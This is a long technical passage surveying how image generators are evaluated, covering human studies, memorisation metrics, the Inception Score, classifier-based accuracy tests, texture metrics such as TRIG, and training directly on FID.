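Stein and colleagues measured variety on ImageNet with the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct images in a set. They calculated it separately for each category, because the score for the whole set mostly measures how different the categories are from one another. With DINOv2 features, real photographs averaged 15.9 and DiT-XL/2 averaged 14.2. GigaGAN, a large GAN, scored much further from the real photographs than most diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID than several of them, so a lack of variety in diffusion models doesn't explain why FID favours GANs.

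This check can't be applied directly to unconditional generators, because they have no categories. For bedrooms, the best available evidence is recall on DINOv2 features, which was 0.28 for the GAN with the best FID and 0.75 for ADM-dropout. Recall depends on image quality as well as variety, but the result gives no sign that the diffusion model's FID was worse because its images were repetitive.

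People might also call a real image fake merely because it is unusual, which would penalise generators with a lot of variety. Stein and colleagues had about 13 people judge each of 2,000 real images per dataset, so they could compare the share who called an image fake with its rarity score. This score is the radius of the smallest nearest-neighbour ball that is centred on a real image and contains the image being scored. It is large in sparse regions.

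There was no correlation on ImageNet or faces, and a small one on bedrooms and CIFAR-10. Some of the "real" bedroom images were computer renderings, which people had correctly spotted. Removing the 6% of bedroom images that looked most fake made the bedroom correlation disappear. On CIFAR-10, a correlation of about 0.22 remained with Inception-v3 features, but there was none with DINOv2 features. People were mostly reacting to how real the images looked, though the evidence for this is weaker for very small images.

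People fail to notice when a generator's images lack variety. Stein and colleagues added a version of DiT-XL/2 with much stronger guidance to their study. It fooled people more often than the ordinary version, with an error rate of 33.0% against 28.6%, even though its Vendi score, which measures variety, fell from 14.2 to 5.6. Its Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features was also worse, at 99 against 79, but still better than that of any GAN in the study.

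The design of the test causes this. A participant who sees about 100 generated images would soon notice a repeated portrait, particularly when the correct answer is shown each time. Subtler gaps in variety barely affect the error rate. If 10% of the real people in a collection wear glasses and an otherwise perfect generator never produces anyone wearing them, even an ideal observer misjudges 45% of the images, a higher error rate than participants had with any model in the study.

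### Copied training images

If a generator copied its training photographs, people would misjudge about 50% of the images, because the real images in these tests also come from the training set.

Stein and colleagues therefore searched for copies by computer. For each generated image, they found the nearest training image by pixel distance, then divided that distance by the training image's average distance to its own nearest neighbours. A low ratio means the generated image is much closer to the training image than those neighbours are. The ratio is more reliable than raw distance because plain images, such as a bird against the sky, are close to many others whether or not they are copies.

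Most generators trained on CIFAR-10 produced some exact copies of training images. The search found no conclusive evidence of pixel-for-pixel copying on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. It did find near-copies on ImageNet and bedrooms, which reproduced the content of a training image with different pixels. These made up less than 0.5% of DiT-XL/2's output. The search could not detect a generator that combined pieces of several photographs.

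Three published metrics are supposed to detect copying automatically. AuthPct is the percentage of generated images that count as authentic, where an image fails if it is closer to its nearest training image than that training image is to any other training image. The $C_T$ score tests whether training images are closer to generated images than to real images held out of training, and a strongly negative value indicates copying. FLS-POG places a bell curve around each generated image and reports how often the curve fits the training images better than the held-out ones.

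In a controlled test, Stein and colleagues used a VAE of faces to make reconstructions that were closer and closer to the training images. AuthPct fell from nearly 100% to 20% and $C_T$ became increasingly negative, as they should, but FLS-POG barely changed. On generators trained on CIFAR-10, none of the three reliably tracked the share of copies that the direct search found.

The deciding test replaced the training images with held-out images that the models had never seen. AuthPct and $C_T$ gave nearly the same scores as before, so they were responding mainly to something other than copying. A simulation with points in five clusters shows what that might be:

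| Simulated generator | AuthPct | $C_T$ | $C_T$, modified | FLS-POG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, makes new points | 41.2% | −0.23 | 0.05 | 60.1% |
| Repeats the five cluster centres | 20.0% | −16.14 | −0.86 | 60.0% |
| Copies training points | 0% | −25.26 | −16.71 | 89.7% |

AuthPct rates most points from the perfect generator as inauthentic, and the $C_T$ score strongly signals copying for a generator that has merely collapsed to a few points. In Deo and colleagues' work on brain scans, an authenticity measure fell as they added copies. That drop is a weaker warning sign than it appears, because other changes can also lower such a measure.

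Stein and colleagues reduced the confusion with collapse by swapping the roles of the training and generated images in $C_T$, but the modified score still didn't track the measured share of copies well. They recommend searching for copies directly with the calibrated pixel distance and reporting the share found. They advise against using this share to compare generators, because the threshold for calling something a copy has to be adjusted by hand for each dataset and model.

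## Classifier evidence: scoring images with trained networks

Stein and colleagues needed more than a thousand participants for their human study. A trained classifier, a network that sorts images into categories, can process the same images in minutes. FID uses only a classifier's internal features, but evaluators can also use its decisions, such as an image's category, whether it is real, or how good it looks.

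### Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, wanted an automatic substitute for human judges. Their program runs each generated image $x$ through an Inception network trained on ImageNet, which returns a probability $p(y|x)$ for each of 1,000 categories $y$. Averaging these probabilities over all the images gives $p(y)$, the overall spread of categories. The Inception Score measures how far the individual predictions differ from that average:

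$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

A higher Inception Score is better. Its logarithm equals $H(y)-H(y|x)$, where $H$ is entropy, $x$ is an image and $y$ is the category the network predicts. A generator scores well when the network is confident about each image, which makes $H(y|x)$ small, and the images together cover many categories evenly, which makes $H(y)$ large. The score runs from 1 to the number of categories. Salimans and colleagues recommend using about 50,000 images, because the spread of categories is hard to estimate from a few, and they report that the score agreed well with human judgement.

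The score doesn't measure variety within a category. Suppose the classifier has ten categories and the generator makes only ten images, one perfect example of each category, which it repeats forever. Each prediction is 100% for one category, and the average prediction is 10% for every category. The KL divergence is therefore $\ln 10$ for each image, and the score is 10, the maximum. A second generator never repeats an image and covers the categories evenly, but the classifier gives each of its images 90% for the right category and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest. This generator scores only 5.8.

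The formula also has no term for real images. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) uses a one-dimensional example to show what can go wrong. The real data come equally from two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1 and 1. A generator that outputs only enormous positive and negative numbers gets the best possible score of 2, because none of its outputs are ambiguous. The real data score lower because some values lie between the centres.

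Barratt and Sharma also attacked the actual network. Starting from random images, they adjusted the pixels to raise the network's confidence in one category, cycling through the 1,000 categories. The resulting images scored 986 out of 1,000, when the best published scores were around 10. A generator that stored suitable training photographs would also score very well, so they ask researchers to report a separate check for copying.

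The score means very little for faces and bedrooms. ImageNet has no category for an ordinary face. If the network gave every portrait the same vague prediction, $p(y|x)$ would equal $p(y)$ and a perfect portrait generator would score 1, the minimum. In practice the predictions would vary with things like sunglasses, wigs and bow ties, which do have categories, and the score would depend on how evenly the generator distributed them. A real bedroom may contain a bed, a lamp and a wardrobe, so the network would split its probability among them, which would lower the score.

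The mismatch matters even for CIFAR-10, the collection on which Salimans and colleagues tested the score. Barratt and Sharma found that the network's ten most common predictions for CIFAR-10 photographs included "milk can" and "fox squirrel". The average entropy of its predictions was 4.7 bits on these photographs, compared with 6.5 on random noise and 2.0 on ImageNet photographs. Two versions of the network with almost the same accuracy gave the same CIFAR-10 photographs scores of 9.7 and 10.9, a gap larger than many claimed improvements. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) reports that neither half of the score behaves as intended on CIFAR-10 and that the score as a whole mainly measures diversity.

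Researchers still report the Inception Score for ImageNet models, where the categories at least match those the network was trained on. The score can improve while FID worsens. In *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), raising the guidance of one class-conditional model from 1 to 7 increased its Inception Score from 205 to 346 but worsened its FID from 7.7 to 25.1. Stronger guidance makes images easier for the network to recognise but, as in Chen's tests, less varied.

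### Training on generated images, testing on real ones

Training a classifier on generated images and testing it on real photographs helps show whether the generated images are varied enough. If the generator reproduces the real population, the classifier should label real photographs as accurately as one trained on real photographs. If every generated balloon looks alike, the classifier will fail on balloons that look different.

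Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied this to ImageNet. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same category, trained a standard network (ResNet-50) on the replacements, and measured its accuracy on real validation photographs, which they call the Classification Accuracy Score. The table shows results at 256×256 pixels for BigGAN-deep, a GAN, and VQ-VAE-2, an autoencoder with a second network that generates its codes. Lower truncation values mean less variety.

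| Training images | FID | Inception Score | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 332 | 73.1% |
| Real photographs passed through the VQ-VAE-2 autoencoder | 8.69 | 204 | 69.9% |
| VQ-VAE-2 samples | 38.05 | 43 | 54.8% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 11.78 | 109 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 7.42 | 215 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 20.75 | 339 | 5.1% |

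At the lowest truncation, BigGAN-deep had a higher Inception Score than real photographs, but a classifier trained on its images was wrong 95% of the time. VQ-VAE-2 had a far worse FID than BigGAN-deep at its best setting, but a classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2 images was much more accurate. The reconstructed photographs had a worse FID than BigGAN-deep at truncation 1.0, though they look almost identical to the originals and a classifier trained on them was almost as accurate as one trained on the originals.

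Accuracy can also be measured separately for each category. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images got 0% on balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas, so Ravuri and Vinyals knew where to look for the generator's failures. A per-category FID would be unreliable because each category has too few photographs.

A year earlier, Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, had called the same accuracy GAN-train and paired it with its reverse. GAN-test is the accuracy of a classifier trained on real photographs when it labels generated images. A high GAN-test shows that the images are recognisable, but a generator that had memorised a single training image would pass. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, two GANs were tied on FID at 15.6 and nearly tied on the Inception Score, but the classifiers separated them clearly:

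| Images | GAN-train | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.4% | – |
| SNGAN | 45.0% | 59.4% |
| WGAN-GP, larger version | 26.7% | 40.4% |

Five people who compared images from these two models chose SNGAN's as more realistic in 230 of 500 trials, no better than chance. Shmelkov and colleagues conclude that people miss differences that matter for performance. The two tests may instead have measured different things, since people chose the more realistic picture, while the classifier needed pictures that matched their labels and varied enough to learn from.

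Generated images can be plainly unrealistic and still train a good classifier. When Shmelkov and colleagues replaced between 1% and 20% of the pixels in real CIFAR-10 images with black or white specks, GAN-train hardly changed, while GAN-test fell from 82% to 15%. Ravuri and Vinyals describe a more extreme case, a generator that produces perfect images part of the time and meaningless noise the rest. The noise never resembles a real photograph, so it need not affect what the classifier learns about real ones. The score also fails to detect copying, since a generator that replays the training set gets the same accuracy as real data. Borji adds that such measures depend heavily on the choice of classifier.

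### Labels for an unconditional generator

Both accuracy tests require the intended class of each generated image, which an unconditional generator doesn't provide. *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry, 2017) describes two ways to get these labels.

In one approach, the evaluator trains a classifier on labelled real photographs, uses it to label the generated images, and counts the labels to measure missing variety. Santurkar and colleagues trained five kinds of GAN without labels on collections with equal numbers of images in each category, and none reproduced that balance. With three categories of scene the counts were fairly balanced, but with five some categories almost disappeared, so a coarse set of labels can hide a collapse. The classifier also has to choose a label even for an image that shows nothing recognisable. Using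 its labels to train a second classifier would make the result harder to interpret, because some of the second classifier's accuracy would come from the real photographs used to train the first.

The other way is to train a separate copy of the generator on each category and label each image with the category of the copy that made it. Santurkar and colleagues did this for pairs of categories and trained a classifier on the output. The classifier was about as accurate on real photographs as one trained on less than a hundredth of the real data. This method avoids labelling errors, but the evaluator tests several narrow generators instead of the original one, and a single category is easier to learn than the full range.

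Both methods need some labelled real photographs. For portraits, the labels have to come from attributes such as hair colour or glasses, so the test covers only the variety those attributes describe.

### Recent results with synthetic training images

The 2018 and 2019 results come from generators that are long out of date, but better-looking images haven't closed the gap. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested 13 text-prompted models released between 2022 and 2025. They used each model to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories, trained a ResNet-50 on only those images, and tested it on real photographs. When the prompt was just the category name, newer models generally produced worse training data, even though they followed prompts better.

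To find out why, they trained more classifiers on altered images. Some received only a depth map, which keeps shapes and discards surfaces, and others received only 9×9-pixel patches, which keep texture and discard shape. The depth-map classifiers came much closer to the accuracy of training on real data. They also found that detailed prompts improved accuracy but made the generated images more concentrated, with high density and low coverage.

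These results don't mean that newer models are worse at reproducing their training data. The models learned from huge collections of captioned images and their developers tuned them to please users, whereas the test photographs are ordinary ImageNet pictures. Guo and colleagues' detection rates for prompted portraits had the same limitation. An unconditional generator trained and tested on the same collection avoids that mismatch, though it can still lose variety. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) likewise attributes most of the accuracy differences in its classification tests to the diversity of the generated images, and finds that fine-tuning a diffusion model on the target photographs helps.

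Adding generated images to the real ones measures something different from replacing the real ones. Ravuri and Vinyals got their only improvement, about 0.2%, by adding low-truncation BigGAN-deep images, the kind that did worst as a replacement. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) reviews mixed results from earlier work and trains the generator only on the classifier's own training photographs. Its theoretical bound worsens as the generated images' total variation distance from real ones grows, and improves as they enlarge the training set. An imperfect generator can therefore help when real photographs are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful.

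Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, show that a classifier can be accurate on generated images and still fail on real ones. If the generator misses part of the real population, the generated data does not constrain what a flexible classifier does there. They built an extreme case with 32,200 images made by four recent generators as counterparts to ImageNet photographs. Their classifier mislabelled at most 0.5% of the generated images and 99.25% of the real ones. Ordinary training doesn't lead to this, and across many standard networks, errors on generated and real images rose and fell together. But a classifier can be right on one set and wrong on the other only if it can tell them apart, so the example is also evidence that these generated images differ detectably from photographs.

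### Real-versus-fake classifiers

The classifier two-sample test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied to GANs in 2016, directly measures the difference between real and generated images. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of both, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to label each image real or generated, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance on images it hasn't seen. With 10,000 test images, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so a result more than one point from 50% would be unusual.

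A network's accuracy at telling real images from generated ones sets the same lower limit on the total variation distance as a person's accuracy does, but the network can train on tens of thousands of examples first. It can also detect a loss of variety that people overlook, because it can learn which kinds of image are too common among the generated ones.

A program that replays its training images passes this test, just as it would fool human judges, if the real images come from the same set. If the real images are new photographs, the classifier might detect the program by memorising its outputs. For example, if the program stores 50,000 photographs and the classifier trains on 25,000 of its outputs, about 39% of later outputs will repeat images the classifier was trained on.

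The biggest practical difficulty is that the test is too sensitive. Suppose a generator leaves a faint checkerboard in every image, making alternate pixels 0.1 brightness levels lighter and darker, in random noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels. Nobody could see the pattern, but a program could detect it by averaging all 65,536 pixels of a 256×256 image with alternating signs. The result would be about five times the standard deviation caused by the noise. The picture itself mostly cancels out, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

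Real generators leave similar traces. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained to tell which of four text-to-image models made an image reached 100% accuracy, even after strong random changes to the colours. Passing the images through an autoencoder made almost no difference. Neither did shuffling large patches, so the cues don't depend on the overall composition. Careless file handling can also create a trace. If the photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are not, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly by detecting compression.

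A network and a person can classify the same image differently without either being wrong, because the network detects any consistent difference between real and generated images, including those that human vision doesn't register. A 99% detection rate may not matter for a generator whose images people will look at. The test also can't rank generators once a strong classifier detects all of them almost perfectly. A weaker classifier restores the ranking, but the result then depends on which differences that classifier misses.

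### Detectors as realism scores

Detectors of generated images apply the same idea to generators that were not in the training data. The GenImage benchmark, which *FIND* (2026) uses, has about 1.33 million ImageNet photographs and 1.35 million images from eight generators. Researchers train a detector on the output of one generator and test it on all eight, because a detector used online has to handle images from unknown sources. *Detecting Diffusion-generated Images via Dynamic Assembly Forests* (2026) also uses Chameleon, a test set of generated images chosen because they look very much like photographs.

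If generators are ranked by how often a ready-made detector misses their images, the ranking partly reflects the detector's training data. A generator similar to the one in that data would rank low, and one with unfamiliar traces would rank high even if its images were worse. The universal critic would avoid this problem, but nobody can compute it. Training a new classifier on each generator is fairer, provided that every generator gets the same number of images and the same file processing.

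### Scoring one image without a reference

Image-quality researchers have long wanted to score a photograph when the original is missing. Two widely used methods, BRISQUE and NIQE, which Mittal, Bovik and colleagues developed in the early 2010s, rely on regularities in natural photographs. For each pixel of brightness $I$, the program subtracts the local average $\mu$ and divides by the local standard deviation $\sigma$ plus a constant:

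$$\hat I=\frac{I-\mu}{\sigma+1}$$

BRISQUE and NIQE both start by subtracting the local average from each pixel's brightness and dividing by the local standard deviation plus one. A pixel of brightness 140 in an area with an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 9 therefore gets a value of 2. In an undamaged photograph, these values nearly follow a bell curve whatever the subject. Blur, noise and compression each distort the curve in a characteristic way. BRISQUE summarises the curve's shape and the products of neighbouring values in 36 numbers, which a regression model trained on people's ratings of damaged photographs turns into a score. NIQE fits a multivariate bell curve to the same kind of statistics from clean photographs and measures how far the image's statistics are from it, so it needs no ratings.

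The two methods detect the damage that cameras and file formats cause. A portrait with three eyes can have natural local statistics, and a drawing or microscope image with no defects can score badly. The methods also define normal using a general collection of photographs rather than the population the generator is supposed to reproduce.

Newer scores use networks that respond to content. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP's features to measure how well an image matches the phrases "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", then converts the two similarities into a number between 0 and 1. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can rate a picture in words. Q-Align trains such a model to choose among five levels, from "bad" (1) to "excellent" (5), and then averages the levels, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "excellent" a probability of 0.5, "good" (4) 0.3 and "fair"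 (3) 0.2, the score is 4.3.

In principle, these models can detect an extra limb. But they learn quality from human ratings or captions, so they may also learn human preferences, such as the bias towards attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues found. Like any test that scores one image at a time, they miss lost variety and copying. A generator that repeated its best portrait would get a higher average score than a perfect generator.

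### TRIG: an encoder trained on texture

In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (October 2026) present a metric that scores both single images and whole sets. They argue that the usual encoders are poorly suited to texture because they are trained to ignore it. A network that recognises dogs, for example, must do so whether or not every hair is sharp. Texture matters because generated pictures now get the layout of a scene right but often differ from photographs in fine surface detail.

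Xu and colleagues started from the discriminator of a GAN trained on 2,953 photographs of textures such as bricks, grass and water. These photographs have almost no subject, so the discriminator had to learn what real surfaces look like close up. They froze it, discarded its two deepest blocks, which respond more to whole objects, and added a small trainable network on top. For a 256×256 image, the added network returns a 64×64 map of values between 0 and 1, where 1 means the texture there is consistent with real photographs.

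The added network learned from about 1.1 million deliberately damaged ImageNet photographs. A segmentation program divided each photograph into regions that roughly follow objects and materials. The training program left some regions alone and altered others with one of seven operations, which included several kinds of blur, removal of fine detail in a band of frequencies, and uniform noise. The network had to mark the altered regions and, when two regions had the same kind of damage, give the more heavily altered one the lower score.

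Good photographs also contain blur and noise, such as out-of-focus backgrounds and grain in dim scenes. Xu and colleagues left these natural effects in the undamaged regions so that the network would learn to accept them. In one of their examples, a photograph with a naturally blurred background scored 0.967, and adding further uniform blur to the background reduced the score to 0.462. The training used no generated images, so the network isn't tuned to any generator's traces. The method does assume that planted damage resembles the faults of generators.

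Averaging the 64×64 map gives a score for one image. To compare two sets of images, the program averages the network's 128 features over each image. It then compares the two sets of averages along 1,000 random directions, sorting the values on each as the Monge Inception Distance does. The result is TRIG, and lower is better. Xu and colleagues computed it for 12 class-conditional ImageNet generators, comparing 50,000 images from each with 50,000 real photographs. They used a second real set for the baseline. The table shows eight of the generators, and its columns use different scales.

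| Images | FID | CMMD (×10⁻⁴) | TRIG | Average single-image score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second set of real photographs | 1.49 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.915 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.95 | 4.70 | 0.438 | 0.870 |
| SiT-XL/2 (ODE sampler) | 2.02 | 3.10 | 0.476 | 0.852 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 2.18 | 2.75 | 0.490 | 0.849 |
| PixelMeanFlow-H/16 | 2.30 | 2.50 | 0.667 | 0.840 |
| RAR-XXL | 1.48 | 7.24 | 0.981 | 0.766 |
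| BigGAN-deep | 6.90 | 10.76 | 1.175 | 0.726 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.37 | 4.93 | 1.194 | 0.758 |
| ADM-G | 4.49 | 2.87 | 1.329 | 0.683 |

RAR-XXL, which builds an image piece by piece, has a slightly better FID than real photographs, though Xu and colleagues write that the two real sets are closest under every metric. On TRIG, it is more than nine times as far from the reference as the second real set is. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs, but DiT-XL/2 does much better on TRIG. Stein and colleagues' participants likewise found StyleGAN-XL's images much easier to identify as generated. They misjudged ADM's images nearly as often as DiT-XL/2's, but TRIG ranks the guided version of ADM last. The two studies sampled ADM differently, and texture is only one of the things that people judge.

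Adding mild blur to every set barely changed FID and KID, and under heavy blur both metrics rated the real photographs as less realistic than the generated images. TRIG's scores for all the sets instead moved closer together as the blur destroyed the texture, as a texture metric's scores should.

### TRIG's two human studies

The first comparison with human ratings used RAISE, a collection of 480 generated images already rated for realness. Xu and colleagues sorted the images by rating, split them into 24 groups of 20, and measured each group's distance from 1,000 COCO photographs. The ideal correlation is again −1, here calculated from rankings.

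For the second, they recruited 24 people, who each compared 200 pairs of images from the same ImageNet category and chose the one with more realistic surface texture, or declared a tie. The images came from eight generators and two sets of real photographs. Both real sets ranked clearly highest, but the differences among the generators were less clear. For example, in 102 comparisons between DiT-XL/2 and StyleGAN-XL, people preferred DiT-XL/2 42 times and StyleGAN-XL 16 times, with 44 ties. Xu and colleagues turned the choices into a ranking and correlated it with each metric across the eight generators and one real set. The table also includes Gram-MMD, an earlier texture metric that compares how features from an existing encoder vary together.

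| Metric | Correlation, RAISE | Correlation, ImageNet study | 95% interval, ImageNet study |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | +0.27 | +0.47 | +0.30 to +0.52 |
| KID | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.30 to +0.03 |
| CMMD | +0.04 | −0.68 | −0.80 to −0.62 |
| Gram-MMD, DINOv2 features | −0.69 | −0.60 | −0.77 to −0.47 |
| Gram-MMD, autoencoder features | −0.74 | −0.28 | −0.43 to −0.17 |
| TRIG | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.82 to −0.55 |

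TRIG has the strongest correlation in both studies, but only by a small margin. On RAISE it leads one version of Gram-MMD by less than 0.01. In the ImageNet study its interval overlaps those of CMMD and the DINOv2 version of Gram-MMD, although Xu and colleagues say that TRIG's interval lies below Gram-MMD's. With nine sources, swapping two neighbours in a ranking can change the correlation by 0.07, as much as the difference between TRIG and CMMD. The better argument for TRIG is that it did well in both studies, while CMMD failed on RAISE.

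FID's positive correlations are weaker evidence against it than they appear, because FID is unreliable with few images. Each RAISE group has only 20 images, and the ImageNet study used fewer than 1,000 per source. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, though, because KID, which is more reliable with small samples, showed almost no correlation.

Changing one part of TRIG at a time suggests that the encoder matters more than the distance formula. Replacing the sorted distances with MMD gave slightly stronger correlations in both studies, −0.77 each, while the Fréchet formula weakened them to about −0.6. Starting from a discriminator trained on ImageNet photographs instead of textures turned both correlations positive. Leaving noise out of the planted damage changed the ImageNet correlation from −0.75 to +0.30 but the RAISE correlation only to −0.64. Because one training choice can reverse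 a correlation this sharply, there is reason to be cautious about a ranking of nine sources, even though Xu and colleagues chose their settings without using the human results.

All 12 generators had category labels, so TRIG's value for unconditional models is untested. Its formula needs only a set of real photographs, not labels, so it is easy to apply to portraits or bedrooms. But its small trainable network learned from ImageNet photographs, and close-up human skin may be harder than fur or grass. Xu and colleagues present it as a complement to other metrics, since a face with three eyes could still have realistic texture.

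## Published results: how the measures are combined in practice

Papers that introduce a new image generator typically include a table of FID, Inception Score, precision and recall, followed by grids of sample images. Some also show the training images nearest to a few samples, or report a vote by human judges. For ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, Yang and colleagues computed the four scores in such a table for 50,000 real validation photographs, so readers know what a perfect generator should score.

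| Item | Question it answers | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Do the means and covariances of the images' Inception features match those of the training set? | 1.68 |
| Inception Score | Does a classifier recognise each image confidently, and do the images cover many categories? | 232 |
| Precision | What share of the generated images look like some real image? | 0.75 |
| Recall | What share of the real images look like some generated image? | 0.66 |
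| Sample grid | Do the outputs have visible faults? | – |
| Nearest training images | Are the outputs copies? | – |
| User study | Can people tell the images from photographs, or which generator do they prefer? | – |

A sample grid shows a generator's typical output only if the researchers drew the images at random. Papers usually indicate this with labels such as "uncurated" or "selected".

### Two panels for unconditional generators

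*ROMS-IMLE* (Vashist and Li, 2026) reports almost the whole panel of measures for two unlabeled collections, CIFAR-10 and the CelebA-HQ portraits. Its generator turns noise into an image in a single step. During training, the program generates about five images for every photograph, finds the generated image closest to each photograph, and adjusts the network to bring each pair closer together.

*Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (Yue, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder that spreads the codes of real images evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, so decoding a random point on it gives a new image. The paper reports only FID and Inception Score. The table compares both models with others on unconditional CIFAR-10.

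| Generator | Steps | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, a diffusion model | 100 | 11.18 | 8.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Mean Flows, a flow model | 1 | 2.87 | 10.11 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| StyleFormer, a GAN | 1 | 2.88 | 10.26 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Vashist and Li | 1 | 3.93 | 10.01 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Yue and colleagues | 1 | 35.67 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Yue and colleagues | 6 | 2.34 | 10.2 | – | – |

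Several of these differences mean little. The gap between 2.87 and 2.88 is much smaller than the chance variation between training runs. Two versions of the Inception network gave the same real CIFAR-10 photographs scores of 9.7 and 10.9. The best four Inception Scores all lie between those values, so they can't be used to rank the generators.

Vashist and Li's model has a worse FID than both competing one-step models but much higher precision and recall. The pattern is the same on CelebA-HQ, where StyleSwin, a GAN, has a better FID (5.32 against 6.70) but lower precision (0.70 against 0.96) and recall (0.39 against 0.61). Vashist and Li conclude that their images are realistic and varied, and that FID alone would not have shown this.

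The high scores may have another explanation. A perfect generator would get the same precision and recall as new real photographs, which get only 0.75 and 0.66 on ImageNet. Scores well above the real ones on both measures mean that the outputs lie closer to the training images than new photographs do. A training method that pulls an output towards every training photograph would tend to produce this. Vashist and Li's tables have no row for real images, so they don't show whether 0.91 and 0.80 are too high for CIFAR-10. This baseline is also hard to get, because CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test photographs and training on all 30,000 CelebA-HQ portraits leaves none for testing.

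To check for copying on CelebA-HQ, the paper shows several samples, each with the eight training portraits that have the most similar CLIP features. The portraits all show visibly different people from the sample. Such a figure can rule out widespread copying but not occasional copying. If 1% of outputs were copies, a figure with ten samples would miss them about 90% of the time. The paper has no such figure for CIFAR-10, where the precision and recall most need explaining.

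Both papers also show the images generated while moving gradually from one random input to another. Vashist and Li find that the faces change smoothly and take this as a sign that the model did not memorise its training data. Yue and colleagues find that their animal pictures jump suddenly from cheetah to dog, and count this in the model's favour because a creature halfway between would be unrealistic. Each reading is reasonable for its subject, but the test is weak evidence because either result can count in a generator's favour.

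### Lower FID from longer training

Yue and colleagues trained a class-conditional version of their model on CIFAR-10 for 5,000 passes through the data and then tried 10,000. The longer training improved FID from 1.12 to 0.94, but the images did not become noticeably clearer, and the model sometimes produced near-copies of training images, including a bird that appeared in several sampling runs.

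They point out that the generated bird is a mirror image of the photograph, and suggest that the model learned a transformation instead of copying. This defence is weak because their training program randomly flips half of the photographs, so the model had seen the mirrored bird too. Their unconditional model also trained for 10,000 passes. They don't report how often either model makes copies.

In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026) trained an unconditional diffusion model on greyscale microscope images of plankton and tracked its prediction error on held-out images. The error was lowest after 100 passes and then rose, a standard sign of overfitting, while FID kept improving. When they used the network's internal features to identify plankton species, the version with the lowest error reached 92.4% accuracy,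 and a later version with a better FID reached 88.1%. They attribute the improving FID to the held-out images closely resembling the training images, so that a model that memorises the training set still gets closer to the held-out images on FID. The rising error is indirect evidence of copying, since it doesn't show that any particular output is a copy.

### The ImageNet record and the real photographs it beat

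Yang and colleagues generated 50,000 images from each of the leading ImageNet generators and scored them all with the same software. Of the 22 entries that did not use the group's own training method, 12 had a lower FID than the real photographs, which scored 1.68. All 22 had a higher Inception Score and higher precision than the real photographs. Inception Scores above 300 were common.

The generated images have a higher Inception Score than real photographs because the classifier is less confident about the real ones. A photograph labelled "goldfish" may show a child next to a tank, while a generator that always draws one large goldfish in the middle produces images that are easier to classify.

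In the same paper, Yang and colleagues tried training a generator directly on FID. A reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, but a training step can handle only about a thousand. When they calculated FID from each batch of 1,024 images alone, training worsened the generator's FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

FD-loss separates the images that provide the statistics from the images that the program learns from. The program starts with averages, over 50,000 generated images, of the features and of the feature products needed for the covariance. At each step it generates a new batch, blends the batch's averages into the running ones with a weight of 0.1%, and calculates the Fréchet distance from the result. It then adjusts the generator so that the new images would have made that distance smaller. In this phase the program uses only the stored means and covariances of the real photographs, not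 the photographs themselves.

The method lowered that generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81 and brought the best models to 0.72. The extra training also worked on JiT-L, a model meant to generate in 50 steps, lowering its one-step FID from 292 to 0.73.

An FID of 0.72 is far below the 1.68 of new photographs. It is also below the 0.85 that *The Fault in Our Metrics* reports for 50,000 real ImageNet photographs against the full training set, although that figure was computed with different software. Since real photographs score higher than 0.72, a lower FID at this level can't mean greater realism.

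### Six encoders instead of one

Yang and colleagues repeated the training with other encoders in place of Inception-v3. Two of them, SigLIP and MAE, are new to the comparison. SigLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, as CLIP did, and MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The last column gives the six-encoder ratio. Lower is better, and new real photographs score 1.

| Encoder used for training | FID | Inception Score | Six-encoder ratio |
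|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original generator) | 3.31 | 255 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 295 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 347 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 399 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE together | 0.94 | 308 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 232 | 1.00 |

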